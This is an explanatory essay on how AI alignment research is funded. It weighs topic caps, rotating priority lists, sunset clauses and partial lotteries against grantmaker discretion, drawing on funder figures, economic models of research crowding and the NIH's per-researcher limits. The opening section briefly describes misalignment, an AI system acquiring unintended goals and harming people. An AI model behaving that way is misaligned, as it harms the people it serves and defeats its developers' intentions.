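# Caps, rotating priority lists and sunset clauses in alignment grantmaking

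## How alignment grants are made and what the four rules change

Topic caps, rotating priority lists, sunset clauses and partial lotteries are rules a research funder adopts to settle in advance some of what it would otherwise decide case by case. Public science agencies have used such rules, but funders of AI alignment research have seldom tried them, so most of the evidence comes from outside the field.

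Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to notice when they don't. The danger is misalignment, in which a system acquires goals nobody gave it and harms people while pursuing them. Funders group this research into topics, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do). The four rules respond to a concern about herding, in which researchers or funders favor a topic more than its merits justify because others have chosen it.

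### Who pays

Private donors pay for much of the alignment research done outside the AI companies. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a public tally dated 1 November, covers thirteen funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants mainly to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient gave $409 million in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, came next with $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which then distributed Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, gave $35 million, and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic gave $30 million. Including four smaller funders, the 2025 total was about $566 million, 72% of it from Coefficient.

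Manifund expects funding in 2026 to be much larger and less concentrated, with Coefficient giving $1 billion of about $1.85 billion, or 54%. It expects the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, to go from giving nothing to giving $250 million, and Longview to reach $200 million. These last two figures are uncertain, because by November the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants and Longview had taken down the page announcing its target.

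The 72% is also imprecise. Some sums are counted twice, because Coefficient funds organisations that make grants themselves. Coefficient's figure combines a fund for AI ($324 million) and a fund for opportunities across global catastrophic risks ($85 million); without the second, its share falls to 67%. The money also pays for policy work and training programmes. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises fellowships with the funder's technical team, that team made more than $150 million of grants in 2025. The total excludes government money. The UK AI Security Institute runs an Alignment Project of over £27 million with private co-funders, and the American agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation pay for university research on interpretability and control.

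None of this changes the basic picture, which Coefficient Giving does not dispute. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it described itself and Good Ventures as a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and admitted that it had been slow to act on the rising value of technical safety work.

Coefficient's share is so large that a rule it sets for itself comes close to being a rule for the field. If it had been spending half its 2025 money on one topic and had then capped that topic at 30%, the other listed funders would have had to redirect about half of their giving to make up the difference. On the 2026 figures they would need to redirect about a quarter, which is still a large change for a dozen organisations with their own plans.

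They might not want to, either. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, compares Coefficient's position to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, and argues that smaller organisations usually follow the dominant funder's assessments. Lewars advises large donors and declares an interest, but also reports first-hand that grantees in strategy meetings asked what Coefficient would think. The other funders are not fully independent, since Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

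One donor's internal decision has already worked this way. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes, worth less than 5% of its annual giving, and by default take on no new causes in the near term. It gave its leaders' limited time as the reason and told grantees that the decision did not reflect the value of their work. A contributor to the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* estimated, speculatively, that the research organisation Rethink Priorities had lost significant funding for work on digital sentience, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences. Some replacement money arrived, but without long-term commitments. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again willing to consider work on digital minds.

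### From first contact to renewal

A grant begins in one of two ways. In passive grantmaking, the funder judges the proposals it receives. It often invites them by publishing a request for proposals, a public call for applications that usually lists the topics it wants. In active grantmaking, the funder picks a gap and recruits people to fill it.

The best-documented example of the passive route is Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, which closed to most applicants in April 2025. Coefficient expected to spend about $40 million in five months across 21 research areas. Applicants sent a 300-word expression of interest and could expect a reply within two weeks. Invited applicants then submitted their plans and budget, and Coefficient aimed to decide within about two months of submission. Typical grants would range from $50,000 to $5 million.

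In the active route, the funder initiates the project. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient's governance team said its staff scope a project that would fill a critical gap, headhunt a founder, and persuade that person to take the money and reshape the project around their own strengths. The team said it worked this way because it never receives promising applications for most of the activities it would like to see. In September 2026 Coefficient went further with Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new safety organisations. According to Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*, the project uses talent scouts and offers a bounty for successful referrals. Strong candidates get a short pitch meeting, and Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a funding range of $200,000 to more than $200 million.

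Both routes are much the same after first contact. In Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator talks to the potential grantee and writes a short note for senior staff. If they agree, a fuller investigation follows, which usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time. It covers the case for the work, the likely difficulties, and what the grantee would do with larger or smaller sums. Senior staff then approve or refuse the grant, often within two weeks. Finally, the foundation that pays makes its own legal checks, and over 99.5% of the grants that reach this stage go through.

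Coefficient has since shortened the process. By September 2026 a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Coefficient approved one $10 million grant, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, 12 days after the first conversation.

While a grant runs, the investigator commonly checks in every six months. As the end date approaches, a grant that is eligible for renewal gets a new investigation. Coefficient Giving notes that this can be faster and simpler than the first, and can skip the opening stage if the amount has not grown much. Practice varies when a renewal is declined. Coefficient Giving tells its farm animal welfare grantees that the team often provides one more year of funding at the same level but does not guarantee it.

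### How discretion can lead to herding

Grantmakers can fund unfashionable topics under this process, but herding can still arise through a feedback loop that begins with the call for proposals.

Coefficient Giving marked eight of the 21 areas in the 2025 call with a star, as favourites, and three with a dagger, as areas with a high bar. It advised applicants who could choose between areas to avoid those with a dagger and ideally to pick one with a star. Four of the starred areas were in the adversarial machine learning cluster, where one team tries to break the safety measures that another has built. The three areas with a dagger were more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and wholly new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Coefficient acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not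 an objective ranking.

Applicants then adapt, since a researcher who could work on any of several problems has an obvious reason to propose the starred one. Universities also publicize what funders want. Ohio State's *Event Recap* records a faculty briefing on the topics, sums and deadlines in calls from Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, another science funder. Applicants who win a grant have an easier path to the next one. In 2026 Coefficient was urging its strongest grantees to propose bigger plans. It renewed the research group Epoch AI for $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, about a funding database for smaller projects, describes the established funders as especially well suited to repeat grantees and opportunities already in their networks.

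Past grants influence the funder's next call for proposals. According to MATS, junior grantmakers who draft a section of a call usually do a long literature review and gather opinions from many outsiders. A topic that received money last time will have more papers to review and more people to consult. Funders also learn from applications. Coefficient Giving called its 2025 request "partly an experiment" to learn about demand for funding. But a large number of applications on a starred topic is weak evidence of what researchers would have proposed without the star.

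These documents show that each step happens, but not how strong the loop is. A good topic ought to attract people, so a crowd alone is not a sign of herding. A better test is marginal return, the value added by the next dollar spent on a topic. Herding does harm when the marginal return on a crowded topic has fallen below that on a neglected one and the money keeps going to the crowded one. Funders can only guess at marginal returns, so even a striking pattern, such as the concentration on evaluations in 2024, could have more than one explanation. Grantmakers can also use their discretion to direct money away from crowded topics. In the same 2025 call, Coefficient Giving asked for interpretability work that went beyond sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into recognisable features, because it was the most widely studied approach.

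### The case for leaving grantmakers free

A rule applies even when a grantmaker knows of a good reason to make an exception. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, points out that Coefficient's staff see private information about grantees and have watched a decade of grants succeed or fail. In the comments, Muehlhauser mentions knowing specific things that counted against some recent grantees of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A cap would apply regardless of such knowledge, and in a lottery grantmakers could use it only before the draw.

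The other argument is that in 2026 there is plenty of money but too few people to direct it. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year and plausibly more than $100 million. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and Coefficient closed one of its requests for proposals to free staff for it. Any rule that adds paperwork therefore takes time from the search for founders in neglected areas, which may be the more direct remedy for crowding.

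Some readers of the post doubted that the shortage was real. One named five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million and asked why funding them required more staff. Muehlhauser replied that some grantees want other funders, some could spend more but not on work that meets Coefficient's bar, and some were waiting in the queue. Another commenter later posted a rejection letter showing that the advertised jobs had drawn over 1,500 applications. The shortage is therefore of people Coefficient considers good enough, and it depends partly on where Coefficient sets that standard. This hardly matters for the design of rules as long as the standard stays the same.

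Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, reports from conversations with grantmakers that the major funders do not seem to judge proposals against any explicit, written strategy. Kim adds that active grantmaking works only if the grantmaker happens to know suitable people. If both observations are right, recruitment can also cause herding, towards whatever the grantmaker's acquaintances already do, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the grantmaker's discretion reflects private knowledge or habit.

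### What each rule fixes

A *topic cap* is an upper limit on the share or sum of a budget that one topic may receive. With a budget B and a 30% cap, for example, spending on the topic may not exceed 0.3 × B. A *topic floor* is a minimum reserved for a topic. Coefficient Giving has used a similar percentage limit for another purpose. Its *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes an older policy that let a programme officer make up to 10% of grants even if senior staff did not agree and could not imagine agreeing if they knew more.

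A *rotating priority list* is a published list of favoured topics that the funder replaces, wholly or partly, on a fixed schedule. Coefficient already expected its 2025 priorities to change over time, and a rotating list would set dates for those changes.

Under a *sunset clause*, funding for a topic ends on a set date unless someone decides to renew it. Individual grants already end this way. The clause applies the same default to the whole topic, so someone has to argue for the topic as well as for the grantee. Under a *scheduled review*, by contrast, funding continues after the assessment unless someone decides to stop it. A decision to end support may come with a *taper*, which is reduced funding for a fixed period.

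A *partial lottery* sets how funders make the final choice. Reviewers decide which proposals are good enough, often fund the best outright, and draw lots among the rest of those. The draw matters most around the *funding line*, the point in a ranking where the money runs out. Such a draw is meant for situations like a small round that grantmaking.ai ran in 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, by Manifund's account, and the $1 million available went to 33 projects.

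| Rule | What it fixes | Where it interrupts the loop | What grantmakers still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic cap | Amount | New grants and renewals piling up under one heading | Which grants fit within the limit |
| Rotating priority list | Timing | The signal that applicants receive from a call | Which topics go on the list, and which proposals win |
| Sunset clause | Duration | Renewals that carry a topic on by default | Whether the topic deserves another term |
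| Partial lottery | Final choice | Reviewers' preference for the familiar among close rivals | Which proposals qualify for the draw |

How much each rule changes depends on which grants it covers. Coefficient planned to give $40 million through its 2025 call, roughly a quarter of what its technical team gave that year, so a rotating list that applied only to calls would not have affected most of the money. A lottery needs a pool of comparable proposals that are considered at the same time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has such pools because it works in rounds, but Coefficient considers most grants one at a time and compares each with a general bar, so it has no ranking or funding line. Caps and sunset clauses can cover recruited grantees as easily as applicants if the funder can tell which topic each grant belongs to.

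## Caps on spending per research topic

A topic cap replaces part of a funder's judgement with a fixed number. This could help only if the funder sometimes makes mistakes, since a cap would be useless to a funder that made none.

### The allocation problem

Suppose a funder has a budget B to divide among n topics. It spends xᵢ on topic i, and fᵢ(xᵢ) is the value of the research that results. The funder's problem is to maximise

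f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ B.

Returns usually diminish, since the strongest groups get money first and later projects overlap with earlier ones. The marginal return on a topic is the slope of its curve, fᵢ′(xᵢ), which falls as spending rises. At the best division, every topic that receives money has the same marginal return:

f₁′(x₁) = f₂′(x₂) = … = λ.

If one topic had a higher marginal return than another, the funder could gain by moving a dollar to it from the other. The best allocation therefore gives every funded topic the same marginal return, λ, and gives nothing to a topic whose first dollar would return less than λ. The topics' shares can still be unequal, because a topic with many good projects may absorb most of the budget before its marginal return falls to λ.

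A cap at share c adds the condition xᵢ ≤ cB. The funder could already choose any division that meets this condition, so the best capped division cannot beat the best uncapped one. A cap therefore either changes nothing or loses value for a funder that knows the curves and solves the problem correctly. The loss is slight when the cap is just below the optimal amount, because the displaced dollars produce almost as much value elsewhere. It grows roughly with the square of the amount displaced.

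Any case for a cap must therefore start from something the funder gets wrong or leaves out.

### What a cap can correct

Grantmakers may overestimate the returns on fashionable topics. Even without fashion, when a funder compares many uncertain estimates, the highest is more likely than the rest to be too high. Herding makes this worse if grantmakers treat other people's choices as independent evidence when those choices all rest on the same few results. A funder that knows about the bias could correct for it by lowering its estimates. A cap makes more sense if the people assessing proposals are unlikely to apply that correction, for instance because they like the topic and know the applicants.

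Funders may also ignore each other's spending. The marginal return on a topic depends on its total funding, including money from other donors, governments and the AI companies' own research teams. Suppose a funder has $10 million for two equally promising topics, and one already gets $8 million from others. If the funder ignores that money and splits its own evenly, the totals are $13 million and $5 million. It should instead give $1 million to the first topic and $9 million to the second, so that each gets $9 million in total. A 30% cap on the crowded topic would help, bringing the totals to $11 million and $7 million. But a 30% cap on every topic would rule out the best split, which puts 90% of the funder's money into one topic. A cap has to count all funders' spending to correct this error.

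Similar projects can also fail together. Suppose a topic rests on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and each project has a 50% chance of success if it is, or 25% overall. Two projects on that topic have a 37.5% chance of producing at least one success, while two projects on topics with unrelated assumptions have a 44% chance. A funder that judges proposals separately will miss this difference. This could easily happen at Coefficient Giving, which considers most grants one at a time.

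However, topic headings are only a rough guide to shared assumptions. In one online discussion, an alignment enthusiast argued that most of the newer research groups had correlated approaches because they all worked within current machine learning and related ideas. A reader replied that agent foundations, the mathematical theory of ideal decision-makers, was wildly different from interpretability. Both could be right, since the first claim was about newer groups and the reader compared an older group with a newer one. If interpretability shares an assumption with five other topics, a cap on interpretability alone would do little to limit spending on work that relies on that assumption.

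A funder learns about a neglected topic by funding some work on it. The first grants show how many capable people apply and whether they make progress, which improves later decisions. A funder that looks only at the expected results of each grant will gather too little of this information. Some people in alignment believe there is little time left to use it, which would make it less valuable. A cap also encourages this learning only indirectly, because the money it frees may go to the second most popular topic rather than to a neglected one.

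### Why researchers crowd into the same problems

Researchers can crowd into a topic even when everybody values it correctly. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models researchers who choose freely among open problems of known value. Each extra person raises the chance of solving a problem by less than the one before, and everyone working on it is equally likely to win the reward. If m people work on a problem worth z and solve it with probability P(m), each can expect zP(m)/m, the average return. The last person to join adds only the marginal return, zP′(m), which is smaller, and the difference comes out of the expected rewards of the people already there. Free choice equalises average returns across problems, but the best division of researchers would equalise marginal returns.

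Their simplest example has two researchers and two problems, worth 3 and 1. One researcher alone solves either problem with probability 3/8, and two together solve it with probability 1/2. If the first researcher takes the more valuable problem, the second can expect 0.75 by joining and 0.375 by taking the other problem, so the second joins. Joining adds only 0.375 to the expected total, the same as taking the other problem would. The other half of the second researcher's expected reward comes out of the first researcher's.

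If both can try again in a second period, splitting up becomes the better plan because it leaves better unsolved problems for that period. Its expected total is about 2.55, compared with 2.50 if both start on the valuable problem. Both still choose the valuable problem because neither gets the full benefit of leaving good problems for later.

The loss in this example is only 2%, but it can be much larger. When researchers stay idle after their problem is solved, Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the best division is worth at most about 20% more than free choice, for one family of distributions of problem values. When researchers can move to new problems at a cost, and problem values are based on patent estimates, free choice delivers about 28% of the best possible value. These are rough calculations about commercial inventions. In one special case, free choice gives the right division: when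 a 1% increase in researchers always raises the chance of discovery by the same percentage, however many are already working on the problem.

How much of this applies to alignment depends on who chooses the projects. The researchers in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model have no common funder, whereas Coefficient is large enough to act somewhat like the planner in the model. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that grants could reduce crowding if funders consider more than a project's return. But a funder that judges each proposal by its own chance of success, and funds every one above a fixed standard, will repeat the researchers' error. Much of the model's estimated loss comes from solving good problems too early, which fits alignment poorly because people who expect powerful AI soon have little reason to save good alignment problems for later.

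A growing budget may bring a different distortion, a bias toward quick projects. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, argue that higher rewards attract more firms, which gives each firm a stronger reason to finish something quick before its rivals do. They tested this on drug development in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic. By their estimate, the best allocation would have had 74% more firms working on vaccines, which were slower to develop and more valuable than treatments. Racing explained only a small part of this gap, most of which disappeared when they assumed that firms could collect the full social value of their inventions.

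Alignment funding is growing fast, and similar pressure could favour papers that a small team can finish in a few months. A topic cap would not prevent this, because quick and slow projects can fall under the same topic. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) concludes more generally that a remedy must take account of the inventions people could have pursued but did not. A cap depends only on how much money a topic has received, so somebody still has to find out what the alternatives are worth.

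### Letting applications set the shares

Funders can also divide a budget by formula instead of choosing an amount for each topic. The European Research Council gives each field a share of the budget in proportion to the number of applications it receives, so applicants in all fields have the same success rate.

*Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* (Adda and Ottaviani 2024) describes a side effect of the formula. Applying takes time, so weaker researchers do not apply if reviewers agree closely about quality, because they know they will lose. More of them apply when reviewers' judgements are noisy, so the noisier field gets more applications and, under the formula, more money. In the extreme case of perfect review, nobody applies. Researchers outside the winning fraction drop out, the budget shrinks with the number of applications, and the weakest of those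 remaining then drop out for the same reason, until none are left.

Until 2014, the European Research Council's funding formula divided money among panels within each of three broad domains. A reform then applied the formula to all panels together. Funding for the social sciences and humanities rose 60%, while funding for the life sciences fell 20%. Adda and Ottaviani used reviewers' grades from Norway's research council to measure noise in each field. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a field's noise raised its budget share by about 0.4 standard deviations.

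Such a formula would suit alignment badly. Reviewers probably agree less about conceptual work than about a proposal to build a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Noisy review attracts applicants, so conceptual work could gain funding for reasons unrelated to its value. Starred topics also attract more proposals, so letting proposals determine the budget would strengthen the feedback loop that a cap is supposed to interrupt. A fixed sum for each topic would not stop noisy review from attracting applicants, but the extra applications would not increase the topic's budget.

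### Evaluations in 2024

Coefficient's 2024 grants for technical AI safety, made when it was called Open Philanthropy, are the clearest case for asking what a cap would have done. In October of that year, an outside analyst counted $28 million of these grants in its public database. Evaluations and benchmarks had received 68% of the money, mostly through one request for proposals. Excluding those two areas, technical funding had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The analyst classified most grants by their names alone and acknowledged errors.

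The concentration stemmed from a November 2023 call for benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Coefficient Giving later reported that the UK and US governments' AI safety institutes had used two of the resulting benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Cybench, to test new models before release. It also reported that some relevant benchmarks were already close to saturation, the point where models score so well that the test no longer distinguishes them.

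Evaluations received about $19.0 million by this count, and all other topics received about $9.0 million. A 30% cap would have limited evaluations to $8.4 million and freed about $10.6 million. Open Philanthropy would have had to more than double its funding for the other topics to spend all of the freed money.

Whether that would have been an improvement depends on how much funding evaluations deserved. One can estimate this roughly by assuming that each doubling of spending on a topic adds the same value, and by treating all other topics as a single pool with good uses for the extra money. The table shows the change in the total budget that would have had the same effect as the cap.

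| Best share for evaluations | A 30% cap is equivalent to |
|---|---|
| 30% | 35% more money |
| 40% | 15% more money |
| 49% | No change |
| 60% | 16% less money |
| 68% | 26% less money |

A cap breaks even when the best share for a topic is about halfway between the cap and what the funder would otherwise have spent. A funder can therefore set a useful cap without knowing the best share exactly, but it needs good reason to think it is overspending by a wide margin.

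In a reply, a programme officer agreed with most of the analysis, including the role of the call. The officer said $28 million was a modest underestimate and not directly comparable with earlier years, because the year had two months left and some approved grants were not yet on the website. The officer also disputed the analyst's suggestion that evaluations do little to make systems safe, arguing that tests showing what models can do, and how fast this is changing, can persuade people to adopt costly safeguards. On that view, the best share for evaluations might have been high.

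The officer did not say whether good proposals on other topics had gone unfunded. The 68% is weak evidence either way, since a call for benchmarks brings in proposals for benchmarks. Later events suggest that a funder could have found other work by asking for it. Coefficient Giving said in its 2025 call that it could spend substantially more than planned if the applications were good enough, and its technical team made more than five times as many grants that year as in 2024. On a much smaller scale, the Corrigibility Research Fund pays for work on AI systems that accept correction and shutdown. According to Manifund, its first round in 2026 drew more than 100 applicants and made eight awards, worth $132,000.

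This suggests that a cap would have had its main effect at the planning stage, though it doesn't show that $10.6 million of good proposals was available in 2024. A funder that knew in November 2023 that one large benchmark call would use up the year's allowance could have made that call smaller and opened another. Grantmakers who discovered the cap in September could only have rejected proposals.

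Nobody appears to have published a comparable breakdown by topic for 2025 or 2026. Manifund gives totals for each funder, but its notes suggest a new count by topic would be difficult because public records are incomplete. Coefficient's main AI fund listed $240.6 million in grants for 2026 by the start of November, but the public database left out a $160 million grant to Resolution and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Outsiders could not use such records to check whether Coefficient was keeping to a cap. A few grants this large could also use up a topic's allowance for the year, and funders would still have to decide how to count grants that run for several years.

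### Softer limits and reserved sums

Instead of setting a hard cap, a funder can get some protection against crowding by raising its quality bar as spending on a topic rises. Suppose it normally requires 10 units of expected value per dollar and adds one unit for every ten percentage points of the budget that the topic already has. A proposal on a topic with 30% of the budget needs an expected value of 13 units per dollar. Unlike a hard cap, this rule still lets the funder support an exceptional project on a crowded topic.

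A rising bar has the weakness of relying on the estimates that may be causing the problem. If grantmakers overrate a fashionable topic by half, a project worth 9 units will look like 13.5 and pass the bar. A hard cap limits spending on the topic however inflated the estimates are. So a hard cap suits a funder that doubts its estimates, while a rising bar suits one that trusts its project estimates but tends to forget the rest of the portfolio.

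Unlike a cap, the high bar that Coefficient Giving set for three topics in its 2025 call did not depend on spending. At least one of the three, wholly new approaches to aligning superintelligence, was probably not crowded.

A topic floor sets a minimum for spending on a topic. If the aim is to learn about a neglected topic, a floor is more direct than a cap on something else. The funder may pay for weak projects just to reach the minimum, so it needs permission to leave part of the money unspent. The Corrigibility Research Fund has something close to a very small floor, since it promises at least $200,000 in grants and prizes for 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also reserved money for particular topics. Manifund lists three themed rounds in 2026, with $2–4 million each for climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. None of these is an alignment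 topic, but the mechanism would be the same for one.

Spending can easily exceed a planned amount that isn't binding, as the same fund's main round shows. The fund divided the round into three tracks and expected to give $2–4 million through its Freedom track, but the recommendations for that track came to $31.2 million. A $4 million cap would have blocked about $27 million of this. The totals don't show whether that would have been a serious loss or a useful restraint.

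### Asking for marginal values directly

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's usual method, the S-process, comes closer than any cap to solving the allocation problem. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, 6 to 12 recommenders state utility functions, and an algorithm uses them to calculate the grants. Each recommender states how much value successive amounts of money would add at each applicant. The first $100,000 might keep a small group running, while the fifth $100,000 would fund a project of doubtful use. The algorithm can then stop adding money to one applicant when the next dollar would do more at another.

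This method records diminishing returns without needing topic boundaries, but it does not automatically account for crowding. Two applicants may plan nearly the same study, so that funding one makes the other less valuable, and their separate curves will not show this unless recommenders allow for it. If recommenders share an enthusiasm, their curves will also reflect it. According to Longterm Wiki, the method favours projects with enthusiastic champions and can produce volatile results from year to year. Favouring champions helps an unusual project that one recommender understands well, but the volatility is hard on organisations that need to plan.

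The method also takes a lot of work. The fund used twelve recommenders in 2026, and the head of the company that runs the process acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. A new platform, Lightcone Commons, is trying a faster version. Manifund reports that the platform expected to grant about $45 million in its first round and hopes to run a round every month. Together, the fund and the platform would handle roughly 6% of the alignment money expected in 2026. Coefficient could ask its own grantmakers for similar curves, but it would have to compare applicants in batches, which would slow the fast decisions it now takes pride in.

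### How caps fail

Applicants can relabel their projects to avoid a cap. If evaluations reach their limit, a team that builds benchmarks has an incentive to describe its next one as something else. There seems to be no direct evidence of this in alignment, where nobody has enforced a cap, but opportunities to relabel are easy to find. Coefficient Giving conceded "overlap and ambiguity" in how it had grouped the areas of its 2025 call. The call listed "control evaluations" under adversarial machine learning, tests for hidden dangerous behaviour under sophisticated misbehaviour, and "interpretability benchmarks" under model transparency, so one team could plausibly apply under all three.

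Grantmakers may also be tempted to relabel projects to avoid a cap. When a funder recruits its grantees, its staff usually write the project description, and a grantmaker who has spent months finding a founder will not want to lose the grant because its topic has reached the cap. Relabelling is worse than having no cap, because the money stays where it was and the funder's records become misleading. A funder could reduce the problem by having someone other than the grantmaker who investigated the grant assign it to a topic before the decision, and by splitting mixed projects between topics. This takes staff time, which Coefficient says it lacks.

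Even when grants are labelled honestly, the boundaries between topics are arbitrary. With 21 areas, the average share is under 5%, so a 30% cap would seldom bind. It might bind often if the funder applied it to the five broad clusters that contain those areas. Splitting evaluations into tests of capability and tests of control would double the amount the funder could spend on evaluations. The choice of budget from which the cap is calculated matters just as much. In 2024, $19.0 million was 68% of the technical grants in the count, but it would have been under 30% of any budget above about $63 million. Open Philanthropy also funded the training of technical researchers through a separate programme, so even a slightly broader definition of technical safety would have reduced the percentage.

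Money may then go unspent. If Open Philanthropy had found nothing else worth funding, a cap based on the planned budget of $28 million would have left the $10.6 million in the bank. A cap based on actual spending would have been much harsher, limiting evaluations to $3.8 million, or 30% of the $12.8 million the funder would then have spent in total. A planned budget is therefore the safer base. The funder can also carry the money into the next year or release the cap late in the year, although applicants who expect a release will wait for it. Saved money is not lost, but a year's delay is a serious drawback in a field that expects its most important years to come soon.

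Other funders may also fill the gap. If a capped funder withdraws $10 million and others replace $6 million, the topic loses only $4 million, but whatever they cut to provide the money loses $6 million. This is easy when a research organisation has several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's supporters, so the group could ask the others for more if one reached its cap. The $10.6 million in the 2024 example equals about a quarter of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave that year. At Coefficient's present size, other funders would find it much harder to replace the money it withdrew.

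A cap can still serve its purpose when other funders replace the money. The field gains a second opinion if those funders assess the evidence themselves and decide the topic deserves support, but if they step in only because Coefficient used to pay, the cap has changed only the source of the money. A limit on how much each researcher may hold, such as the US National Institutes of Health considered, would work differently because it spreads money among people who may all work on the same topic.

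### Whether a funder should diversify at all

Some people reject the idea that donors should spread their money. In 1997 an economist argued to a general audience that if you give your first $100 to one charity, you have judged it the best use of $100. Your gift hardly changes the size of the problem, so you should give your next $100 to the same charity. This holds even if you are uncertain, because your first gift already reflected your best guess. Investors diversify to protect themselves, but a donor who cares only about the recipients has nothing of their own to protect.

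The argument follows from its assumptions. A small gift leaves every topic's marginal return unchanged, so all of it should go to the topic with the highest one. Bryan and colleagues similarly find that a planner with far more resources should put everyone on one project and then move them to the next if returns do not diminish. A funder therefore needs a reason to spread money across topics, usually that returns fall noticeably over the range of its own spending.

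Returns to additional spending surely diminish for a funder with more than half of the field's philanthropic money. They can fall quickly for small donors too. The median grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many individual researchers, was about $8,000 in late 2022, and one donor can easily meet a need that size in full. Defenders of diversification add that a grantee with a hundred small donors is more secure than one with a single large donor, and that many donors bring knowledge no single office has. These are good reasons for a field to have several funders, but they don't show that each funder should divide its own money.

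Another reply concerns disagreement about values. Suppose one project is worth 4 on one moral view and −1 on another, and a second project has the opposite scores. Splitting the money equally gives 1.5 on both views, while funding only one project does harm on one of them. A donor who maximises expected value across the two views would be indifferent between splitting and concentrating if the views had equal weight, and otherwise would fund only the project favoured by the view with more weight. So the reply works only for people who already think that each view deserves some protection.

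A more recent argument is that growth in funding has changed the main danger in grantmaking. When money was scarce, it was paying for the wrong projects, but with billions available it is missing whole kinds of work that standard assessments fail to identify. Proponents want many small grants for different approaches, reviewed after 6 to 12 months. A spending floor or a separate budget for unfamiliar work would support this exploration better than a cap, because capping spending on evaluations does not help grantmakers recognise promising proposals in traditions they don't understand.

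The case against diversification still has force for a small alignment fund. Such a fund can look at where Coefficient's money has gone, pick the topic where another $5 million would do the most, and spend all of it there. A per-topic cap on its own budget would limit how much it could spend on that topic.

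## What limits on grants per researcher have shown at the NIH

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, has twice proposed limiting how much grant support one researcher can hold. These limits apply to people rather than topics, so money that one cancer laboratory gives up may go to another. The proposals are still relevant to topic caps because NIH had to estimate the returns on extra money and decide what to count. They also show how researchers expect each other to evade a limit, and who opposes it.

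### The Grant Support Index

In May 2017, NIH director Francis Collins announced a limit on total support for any one investigator. According to NIH (2017), 10% of its funded investigators were receiving over 40% of the money, and late-career researchers were the only group whose share of funding was growing.

NIH chose to measure a researcher's grants in points rather than dollars, because research costs more in some fields than in others. Each kind of grant was given points for its type, complexity and size, and a researcher's total was called the Grant Support Index. The R01, NIH's standard grant for a single project, was worth 7 points. Small exploratory grants were worth less and large multi-part grants more (Lauer and Roychowdhury, 2021, *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant*). Lauer ran the NIH office that proposed the index. The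 ceiling was 21 points, equivalent to three single-leader R01s.

Researchers above the ceiling could still apply for more grants, but they had to include a plan for getting back under it if they won. NIH expected the limit to affect about 6% of its investigators and to free enough money for about 1,600 new awards, or about 3% of the almost 50,000 competitive grants it was supporting at the time.

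### How NIH measured returns

Collins argued that each extra dollar produces less research as one investigator's funding grows, because managing more staff and projects leaves less time for the science. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* (Wahls, 2018) describes two NIH studies that support this. Wahls, a biochemist, wants stricter limits than NIH proposed.

In one study of researchers funded by a single NIH institute, output of papers and citations tapered off above $300,000 a year in direct costs, which exclude university overheads. Wahls adds that a first R01 of $200,000 a year yields about five publications on average, while a third R01 yields only about one more.

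The other study covered all NIH-funded investigators and used the relative citation ratio, which compares an article's citations with those of articles in the same field and of similar age. The analysts fitted a curve of citation impact against funding, whose slope is the marginal return. The curve was steepest at about $400,000 a year, including overheads, and only 25% to 40% as steep at half or double that amount. The pattern held within individual NIH institutes, among elite investigators, and for both human and non-human research.

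With a fixed budget and plenty of equally good researchers, the best amount to give each one is somewhat above the $400,000 that Wahls calls the "sweet spot." The best amount is the one with the highest average return per dollar. An additional dollar brings the highest return at $400,000, but the average there is lower because a researcher's first dollars bring low returns. The average keeps rising as long as the next dollar returns more than the average so far, so it is still rising at $400,000.

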